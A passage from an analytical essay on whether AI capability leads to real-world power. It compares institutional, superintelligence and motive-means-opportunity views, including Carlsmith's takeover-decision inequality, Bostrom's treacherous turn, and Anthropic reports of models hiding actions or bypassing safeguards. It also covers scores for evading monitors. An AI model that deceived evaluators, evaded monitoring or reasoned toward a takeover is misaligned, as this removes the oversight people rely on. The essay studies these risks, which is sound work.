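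According to Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique*, a consensus is emerging that human achievements come from learning from others and building on pooled knowledge over long periods. On this account, culture also drove the growth of the human brain, so intelligence is partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude more generally that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. They consider "superintelligence" an incoherent concept because it treats capability and power as the same thing.

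Defenders of the view answer that AI systems could use and build technology too. Carlsmith makes this point himself, and adds that AI systems could also form groups, as people do in companies and countries. Bostrom's case already included technology. The Oxford University Press description of his book says that human intelligence gave us bulldozers stronger than any animal's muscles and knives sharper than any animal's teeth. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans started with almost nothing on the savannah, whereas an AI system would start with humanity's existing industry.

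This answer deals well with the long delay in human history, but less well with ownership. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it doesn't have to wait thousands of years for knowledge to accumulate. But it can know how a bulldozer works without having one, and the bulldozers already belong to people who can refuse to lend them. Early humans faced no such owners when they learned to make fire.

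Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to shape human evolution, whereas people can control much about how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that intelligent agents can become powerful through technology, but very little reason to think they would do so before anyone could stop them. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it "a genuinely open question" whether a similar divide will separate people from AI.

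### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even an extremely intelligent system may be unable to predict or learn some things quickly enough to use them. One limit comes from chaos, in which small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches an unacceptable size E after

d × log₂(E/e) days.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, are less accurate than historical averages beyond about ten days.

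An agent can often control what it cannot predict. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it within reach of the flippers, which requires staying at the machine. Chaos similarly limits what an AI system can set in motion and then leave alone, so the system needs lasting access to whatever it wants to steer.

A lack of data is harder for an AI system to overcome through its own actions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge inside organisations is unwritten. They also compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. They expect AI systems to need experiments on people and organisations to gain the most valuable new knowledge, from drug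 trials to tests of economic policy, which societies probably will not let anyone scale up quickly.

That restriction is partly about permission. A system that had escaped human control might ignore the rules for drug trials, but it would still need patients and time for the drug to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster. Similarly, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

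They think the limit is weaker than this suggests, because an intelligent researcher can also shorten the experiments. It can find answers in old data, run many rough tests at once, or design a device that works whichever theory is correct. Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years, and the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget. This shows how much a better method can speed up the work, but the whole project still took 13 years.

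They also cite Einstein, whose theory of general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. Old data can sometimes settle a question, but only if somebody has already collected the right observations, as astronomers had for Mercury.

Limited computing power may also slow a system's attempts to improve itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. When AI does the research, each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1. The article considers a model in which research output depends on computing power with an exponent of about 2/3 and on the number of researchers with an exponent of about 1/3. Eight times as many AI researchers sharing the same computers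 would then do only twice as much effective research. This reduces the effective return to about a third, below 1.

The estimate is based on past averages, and the article warns against applying such models far outside observed conditions. A system might also gain capability by obtaining more computers, but it would need access first, whereas the view usually assumes that capability comes before access.

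### What would count against the view

Good behaviour by AI systems would be weak evidence against the view, because Bostrom expects a dangerous system to behave well at first. A better test would measure how quickly a system can use its access to gain more. Researchers could build a simulated company, give AI models of increasing capability the same small set of affordances, and instruct each model to gain as much further access as it could. Without that instruction, a model that didn't seek access would look unable to get it. A second team would try to detect and revoke each gain.

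If R climbed steadily towards 1 as capability rose, that would support the view, but if R stayed well below 1 despite large gains in capability, that would count against it. The defenders in the test should have their own AI systems, since real companies would, and researchers would have to watch for models that deliberately did badly. If R showed no upward trend over several generations of models, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that a superintelligent system would succeed where weaker ones had failed, but they would need to explain why they expected R to start rising.

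For self-improvement, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers. If AI researchers made little progress without more computers, a confined system would be less likely to improve itself very quickly. For physical technology, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering studies of how much sooner a technology such as nanotechnology could arrive with a large number of AI workers, some of them a hundred times faster than people. If such studies found that even very fast AI saved little time, people would have years to notice an escaped system that still depended on their factories.

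Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it in a matter of weeks. This suggests physical growth could be very fast once under way, but an AI system with no robots would first have to acquire some.

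## The view that power is mainly granted by people and institutions

People and institutions already own the robots, factories and bank accounts that an AI system would need. On the third view, their decisions largely determine how much practical power the system gets, and its own skill matters much less. The fullest case for this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but only as fast as people and organisations learned to use them.

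### Two places to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". This is close to practical power, and it is broader than Carlsmith's definition, which covers only generally useful things. They then draw the route to a catastrophe as a chain with two steps:

more capability → more power → loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People can then intervene only by keeping capable systems from gaining power or by keeping powerful systems from acting against human interests. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could do the first with a very capable system, so they use alignment to try to do the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly do the first, by limiting what capable systems are in a position to do.

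For the company's payment agent, intervening at the second arrow means alignment, or training the agent to have no propensity to misdirect $40,000. Intervening at the first arrow means having the payment software reject the transfer, which limits the agent's access and works whatever its propensity is.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from older fields of engineering to having a human approve every action. They expect that a human who had to approve everything would stop checking carefully, or that the system would lose out to a cheaper, less safe one. The methods they prefer include audits, monitoring, least privilege, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, and designs that make actions reversible. The company could hold each payment for 24 hours so that someone can cancel it, or freeze the account when a day's payments exceed $20,000. The delay would achieve little in the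 week when the manager is away and nobody is checking, but the automatic freeze would still work.

They also expect organisations to hand over power gradually. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The Utah prescribing pilot, which loosens oversight in stages, roughly follows this pattern.

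Bostrom's treacherous turn directly challenges this, because a deceptive system would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, better AI also helps to detect it, and defenders can examine a system's internals. These are real advantages, but nobody has shown that detection will keep up with deception. A bank can enforce a payment limit without knowing anything about the agent's intentions, but the company relies on detection when it decides whether to raise the limit, because it has to judge whether the agent's good record will continue. Intervening at the first arrow therefore still requires some of the knowledge that alignment researchers are trying to obtain.

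The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The words in brackets make the view partly a recommendation. If banks began opening accounts for software agents with no human behind them, an external limit would disappear. That would count against the view as a description, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the banks had made a mistake.

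The guide also separates the argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy from the argument that people can control it without solving alignment. A reader could accept that hospitals will take decades to reorganise around AI and still doubt that hospitals will control the systems they end up with.

### Authority, trust and cooperation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, explains why skill alone might bring a system little power. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, but realised that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, because he had mistakenly defined power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

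Patel argues that power comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Authority in this sense is more than permission. The payment agent's permission lets it use an account, whereas a manager's authority means other employees will do what she asks.

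Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a country does. Jones explains this by arguing that intelligence has large spillovers, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete other firms in ordinary capitalist ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

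The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries also have better schools and nutrition, which can raise test scores. A more serious difficulty, raised in a reader's comment under Patel's essay, is that thousands of nearly identical copies of a capable AI, all pursuing the same goals, might act more like a nation than like one inventor. In that case, the contrast would suggest that AI systems could become very powerful as a group.

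Whether they would depends on who controls what they produce. Britain could tax its inventors' industries and spend the money on ships, but the copies own nothing, so their work would first enrich the company that runs them. However, a system doesn't need authority of its own if people with authority follow its advice. If the manager always signs whatever the agent puts in front of her, the agent has much of her practical power.

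Patel claims that companies currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is not strongly related to power. This could change if companies began training systems to win elections or run large organisations. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that software could have a politician's skills.

### Forecasting as a test

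Owners would find it harder to keep control of a system that was far better than they were at predicting events and persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system is unlikely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

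Their reason is that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the lowest error anyone can achieve. The guide adds that this minimum can change, because better polls allow better forecasts. Computers dominate chess partly because they can examine vast numbers of positions, but Narayanan and Kapoor think computation helps much less in forecasting. They expect trained teams with simple tools to get almost all the useful information out of the available data.

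The word "simple" matters because, if the human team could use any AI, it could copy the best system's forecasts and would hardly ever lose.

Proponents of this view consider most existing tests of persuasion too easy. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Neither test shows whether an AI could persuade an employee to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's $20 game.

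Forecasting is easier to test, and AI has improved at it quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best humans on traditional questions.

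The cup ranks individual entrants, so it doesn't test the claim about teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer test, in which Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
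| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a bot lead of about 6 points to a professional lead of about 6.5. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depended on choosing the best bots.

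Read strictly, the prediction about teams has held so far, because the bots have matched a trained human team but not meaningfully outperformed it. But a tie is only weak evidence for the reasoning behind the prediction. The bots' score should stay near zero if humans and bots are both close to the lowest achievable error, but should become clearly positive over the next few seasons if the bots are still improving. According to Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an Economist article, the key question is whether prediction has limits that neither humans nor AI can pass.

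The questions in these contests also range well beyond elections, so a good average score could hide a weakness in politics. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is more relevant. It comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who study American democracy, and presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. But it has expert forecasts for only six of the main events, which is too few to distinguish a slightly better forecaster from a lucky one.

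For questions about power, it matters even more whether AI can predict the results of an action. Alexander's claim covers only traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win the next election. He lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge. An agent that plans to influence events needs conditional forecasts to compare what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't. A system that wins the Metaculus Cup could therefore still be a poor planner.

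### When granting power pays

The main objection to this view is that institutions limit AI systems' power only if they choose to, and they may prefer to grant it quickly because doing so is profitable. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that institutions change slowly, but argues that competition rewards AI companies for moving fast. It also points out that many people already let AI answer their emails without checking the replies.

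Some institutions reward a capable system without anyone deciding to trust it. A prediction market, for example, pays whoever predicts well. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a start-up founder describes how his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on one such market, Kalshi. The money belongs to the founder, but these returns give him a reason to give the system a larger account and watch it less closely. The market's operators could still slow the system down. Regulators introduced new automatic trading halts after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part.

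Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense", and they point to self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and shut down. Uber, which was known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases support the reply, but there are only a few of them, and the regulator's decision to take away Cruise's licence contributed a good deal to its failure.

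Car crashes are also unusually easy to see and to blame on someone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast self-driving cars with social media, where competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. They think this is partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause.

Even when everyone can see the harm, a company may not have to pay for most of it. Suppose an agent earns its company $1 million a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so society would be better off without the agent. But if the company is worth $100 million, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it still expects to profit from using the agent.

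Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make companies bear the costs of poor safety, and they concede that a sufficiently large company might "take down civilization with it". In the example, holding the company liable would not be enough, because it couldn't pay. A regulator would have to limit the agent's access in advance or require the company to carry enough insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces have strong reasons to grant power quickly and don't need to make a profit.

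Their more recent work still emphasises institutions but takes more seriously one threat to that view, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and treat alignment as one defence among many, but they now also want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, which suggests that the agents could not yet do open-ended research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past.

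This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that external limits hold however much a system improves its own design. Self-improvement should threaten the framework only if those limits can fail, presumably because a sufficiently capable system might get round them or persuade people to remove them, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue.

People also influence who gets power when they decide what kind of AI to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently tends to replace workers, and they want more research on systems that help people work together. A fully automated agent needs access to the payment account, but a tool that checks invoices for a clerk doesn't, because the clerk still controls the account.

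Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles that hold AI back. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars and ask how to speed up drug testing. Yet slow drug trials are one of the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on in 2025. Faster trials would help patients but also let AI systems test their ideas on people sooner.

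## The view that catastrophe needs motive, means and opportunity together

On this view, a catastrophe requires motive, means and opportunity at the same time. Faster drug trials, a larger payment account or a better model would each let an AI system do more, but none would by itself lead the system to do harm. A system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might therefore never cause one, and people can prevent a catastrophe by removing any one of the three.

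### From criminal cases to risk reports

Detectives ask whether a suspect had a reason to commit the crime, the skill and tools to do it, and the chance. A suspect who was abroad at the time had no opportunity, however strong her motive. Military planners similarly judge a rival by its capability and intent. France and Russia could each destroy London with nuclear weapons, but British planners worry much less about France.

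The company's payment agent has the means to misdirect $40,000 because it can write a plausible payment order, which is a capability, and has access to the account, which is an affordance. Its opportunity is the week when the manager is away. Its motive would be a goal or propensity that leads it to send the money. Means and opportunity roughly make up the agent's practical power, and this view adds motive to them.

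Detectives use motive, means and opportunity to investigate a crime that has already happened, whereas people who assess AI risk have to predict harm, which is harder. Many shop workers have debts, a key to the till and an hour alone with it, and most of them steal nothing. The three factors also suit deliberate acts better than accidents. An AI agent could send $40,000 to the wrong account by misreading an invoice, without any motive to cause harm.

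In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that crime can rise even when the number of motivated offenders does not, for example because more homes stand empty during the day. Huang, Zhang and colleagues draw on this theory in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They also point out that Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both framed risk as means, motive and opportunity in 2026 reports.

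Anthropic had separated similar factors the year before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. For each possible route to harm, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, from its goals and propensities, and from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour.

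The evidence was more reassuring about long, covert plans than about single harmful actions. Long plans are harder to complete because each step can fail. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 50-step plan only about 8% of the time. How much capability counts as "means" therefore depends on what the model would have to do to cause the harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage partly by access: a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization" uses them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce. It considers such harm highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would then also depend on the models'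 goals and on monitoring. The company rated the risk from its models at the time as very low but not negligible. It counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause, so its threat model doesn't always require a motive.

A motive also does not have to be hostile. In its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and rare cases in which earlier versions had actively hidden their actions. Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. But if a safeguard prevents a model from finishing a task, a strong tendency to finish tasks may be enough motive to bypass the safeguard.

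### Turning the test into a score

Huang and colleagues tried to measure the conditions by scoring 13 models separately on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They then multiplied the three scores, which reflects the idea that a model needs all three to cause a catastrophe. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets only 0.064, although its average score is 0.57.

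In simulated tests, the combined score correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often the models completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. With only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion.

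This is decent evidence that motive and evasion matter, but weaker evidence for multiplying the factors. A score that added them might have correlated with failures too. The tests counted a failure only if the model completed the objective and evaded the monitor, so two of the three factors were partly built into the outcome. Some of the measures are also questionable. For example, a model that asks users to clarify ambiguous requests gets a higher score for "curiosity", which counts towards misaligned motive, even though most users would want it to ask.

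Monitoring evasion also differs somewhat from opportunity, because it is a skill the model carries from one deployment to the next, while opportunity depends on circumstances at the company, such as the manager being on holiday. An agent with no skill at evasion could still misdirect $40,000 in a week when nobody is looking.

### Taking one condition away

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, though further training usually makes it so. Intelligence and affordances are the means, and goal-directedness is the motive. Opportunity has no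 separate place, so the manager's holiday would again have to count as a change in affordances.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs motive, means and opportunity to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They illustrate the absence of affordances with locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed, and write that such a person has "zero affordances" however intelligent they are. But many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. Bengio and colleagues accept that a confined AI system can likewise act through its operators, so its affordances are hard to remove completely.

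They propose to remove the motive instead. Their "Scientist AI" would build theories that explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would have no lasting goals and no preference about what happens in the world. Because agency comes in degrees, they would also restrict the system's affordances to giving these estimates, so that the design doesn't rely on a single safeguard.

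However, a person can supply a condition that the system lacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and reports the results. The user supplies the goal and the affordances, so the user and the system together work as an agent. To prevent this, they would have another copy of the system estimate the chance that an answer leads to harm and withhold the answer if it is too high. They would also need laws and security around the system, since a determined user might remove that check.

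Several AI systems might also have motive, means and opportunity as a group, even if none has all three alone. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems, each safe because its skills are limited, could collude. An assessor who checks one system at a time could miss the combined risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument for existential catastrophe into six premises about what happens by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

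| Premise | Probability | Product so far | What enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand how power works. | 65% | 65% | Capability |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% | Deployment, and so access |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% | Motive |
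| 4. Some deployed systems meet situations in which they seek power and do great damage, over $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 13.5% | Deployment, opportunity and some actual power |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | Enough actual power to disempower humanity |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | The value of what is lost |

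The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The first premise covers whether highly capable systems can be built, but only the fifth covers whether they gain enough power to disempower humanity. Even if people were certain to be able to build such systems, the chance of disempowerment on these numbers would be about 8% (5.4% divided by 65%). Someone who thinks that highly capable systems almost always gain the power they seek could raise the fifth premise's probability to nearly 100%. That change alone would raise the total to about 13%, two and a half times Carlsmith's estimate.

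He keeps the premises apart because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. He expects incidents on that scale to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. But he warns that corrections could come too slowly if AI speeds up its own development, or if cautious companies lose out to careless ones.

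The third premise concerns whether a system would seek power in the situations it will actually face. Carlsmith says this depends on how the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances interact, so its motive isn't fixed. The payment agent might behave perfectly with a limit of $5,000 and badly with a limit of $5 million. A company could then make the agent safe by keeping the limit low, without changing its objectives.

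In May 2022, about a year after publishing the estimate, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The total would reach 10% if the first five probabilities rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the exact figure. The list is more useful for finding which premises people disagree about than for settling those disagreements.

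### When a takeover attempt would make sense

Carlsmith later came to think that his report had said too little about the choices such a system would face. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what it would take for an AI system to try rationally to take over the world. The conditions fall into three groups:

- Agency. The system can make plans, its behaviour in this case follows from a plan, it sticks to the plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers plans that involve a takeover.
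- Goals. The system cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful.
- Incentives. Its best takeover plan looks better to it than its best plan without one.

People often fail some of these conditions. Someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and gives up after a week can plan but doesn't stick to the plan. Someone who has to get their boss coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world to do it, because that would take too long.

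The incentives depend on five quantities. In a simplified form, a system attempts a takeover if

p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

Here p is the AI's chance of success if it attempts a takeover, S is how much it values the world after a successful takeover, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best plan without a takeover. Means and opportunity determine p, while the other quantities mostly describe motive.

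Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI system that must make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Suppose the system scores outcomes from 0 to 100 by how sure it can be that the paperclip exists, and is already 99% sure. Its best alternative to takeover then scores 99, and a successful takeover scores 100. If people would destroy the paperclip after a failed takeover, failure scores 0. If the system also has no inhibitions about trying, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. By contrast, a system that values success a thousand times as much as its best alternative should try at any chance above 0.1%, if failure is worth nothing to it.

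According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is almost certain, p is close to 1 and it hardly matters how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out, so I is close to 0. The inequality then reduces to S > B, so even a slight preference for the world after a takeover is enough to motivate one.

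If a takeover is difficult, all five quantities matter. A developer could then reduce the danger by giving the system a better alternative, making failure worse for the system, or training it not to deceive people. Even imprecise training against deception might work, because a system with only a few routes to takeover has fewer ways around the rule. The appeal of a takeover also depends on what kind is available. Carlsmith compares this to a person who would gladly accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift, but would see much less point in ruling one that they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons.

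Readers of the essay disagreed about B. One expected AI systems to see almost no value in any plan that people would consider harmless. Another argued that AI systems could often do better by selling their labour and buying what they want, because war is wasteful and other AI systems would resist too. He added that this could hold even when takeover is easy, since takeover might gain them little more than a compromise would. A third reader replied that AI systems could take over without war, perhaps by spreading an ideology that persuades people to submit, or by getting politicians to legalise pollution that kills everyone.

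The argument about trade is strongest in a world where courts and markets protect AI systems and no single system can overpower the rest. Both conditions concern a system's circumstances rather than its goals, so a system with the same goals could have good reason to cooperate in one world and to attempt a takeover in another.

### Conditions that rise together

Requiring several conditions makes a catastrophe less likely, but how much less depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose a particular harm requires capability, access and opportunity. There is a 20% chance that a system is highly capable, and its access and opportunity depend on whether it is:

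| | If highly capable | If not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of access | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of opportunity | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Each condition has an overall chance of 20%. Someone who treated them as independent would calculate

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

But the chances of access and opportunity are much higher when the system is highly capable. If they don't affect each other beyond that, the right calculation is

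0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

The first answer is too low by a factor of 12. If the harm also requires a motive, and a motive is present 10% of the time regardless of capability, both answers fall to a tenth of their value and the ratio between them stays the same.

Sharkey and colleagues expect capability and access to rise together, as do Stix and colleagues. Opportunity may rise too, because Anthropic expects that models as capable as its research scientists would routinely do important technical work with very little human oversight.

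Capability may also affect motive. Huang and colleagues found that versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reasoned before answering scored higher on both capability and misaligned motives. Under Carlsmith's inequality, greater capability could also give a system a motive without changing its goals. The paperclip system has no reason to attempt a takeover while its chance of success is 50%, but it has one if better skills or weaker security raise that chance to 99.5%.

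In COM-B, a similar model from psychology, people act only if they have the capability, the opportunity and enough motivation. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* explains that the motivation must be stronger than the motivation to do something else, much as a takeover plan must beat B. The factors are not independent in this model either. In *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations*, capability and opportunity support motivation, so someone who has a test at home and knows how to use it is more likely to want to take it.

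The links can also reduce the risk. If developers watched their most capable systems so closely that the chance of opportunity fell from 60% to 2%, the risk in the example would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.3%, which is lower than the figure calculated by assuming independence. So whether more capable systems have more opportunity or less depends partly on what developers do as their models improve.

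The reasons for believing that a model lacks motive and means can also fail together. In its February report, Anthropic based its belief that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals partly on tests of the model, and judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate those tests. A model that was better at deception would have more means to do harm, and its good test results would be weaker evidence that it had no motive. Anyone who multiplied a low estimate for capability by a low estimate for motive would need to check that the two estimates didn't rest on the same assumption.

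None of this refutes the claim that all the conditions are necessary. If a system has no goals, it has no motive, however capable it is. But a condition that is missing today gives less protection if greater capability is likely to bring it about.

### Long lists of premises

Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. But this method only works if people can imagine those premises being true. By the fifth premise, they have to picture a world in which companies have deployed dangerous systems that have already done $1 trillion of damage. Someone who still pictures today's world may give too low a probability, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

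He also discusses what Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into many steps. This can work for almost any future event, because people are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, and twenty give 12%, even if the extra steps add no real uncertainty.

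The same method can make safety look unlikely. If each of the next 50 years has a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%.

Carlsmith also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. If his individual probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for the routes it leaves out.

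As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises. He gave a 65% chance that the systems are feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 20% chance that deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already had the longer version in mind and tried to keep the numbers consistent. A better check would give the two versions to separate groups of forecasters and compare their final probabilities.

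A shorter list, however, can hide steps that are uncertain. Carlsmith's 20% estimate covers everything from a system's first attempt to gain power to humanity's final loss of it, including whether anyone stops the system.

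## Whether capability can be defined without reference to power

Carlsmith's six premises concern systems with "advanced capabilities", which he defines partly in terms of power. He says a system has such capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics and war. If this were the only way to define capability, the claim that capable systems gain power might be true by definition, and it would be hard even to state the claim that capability and access vary separately.

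### Defining capability by what it brings

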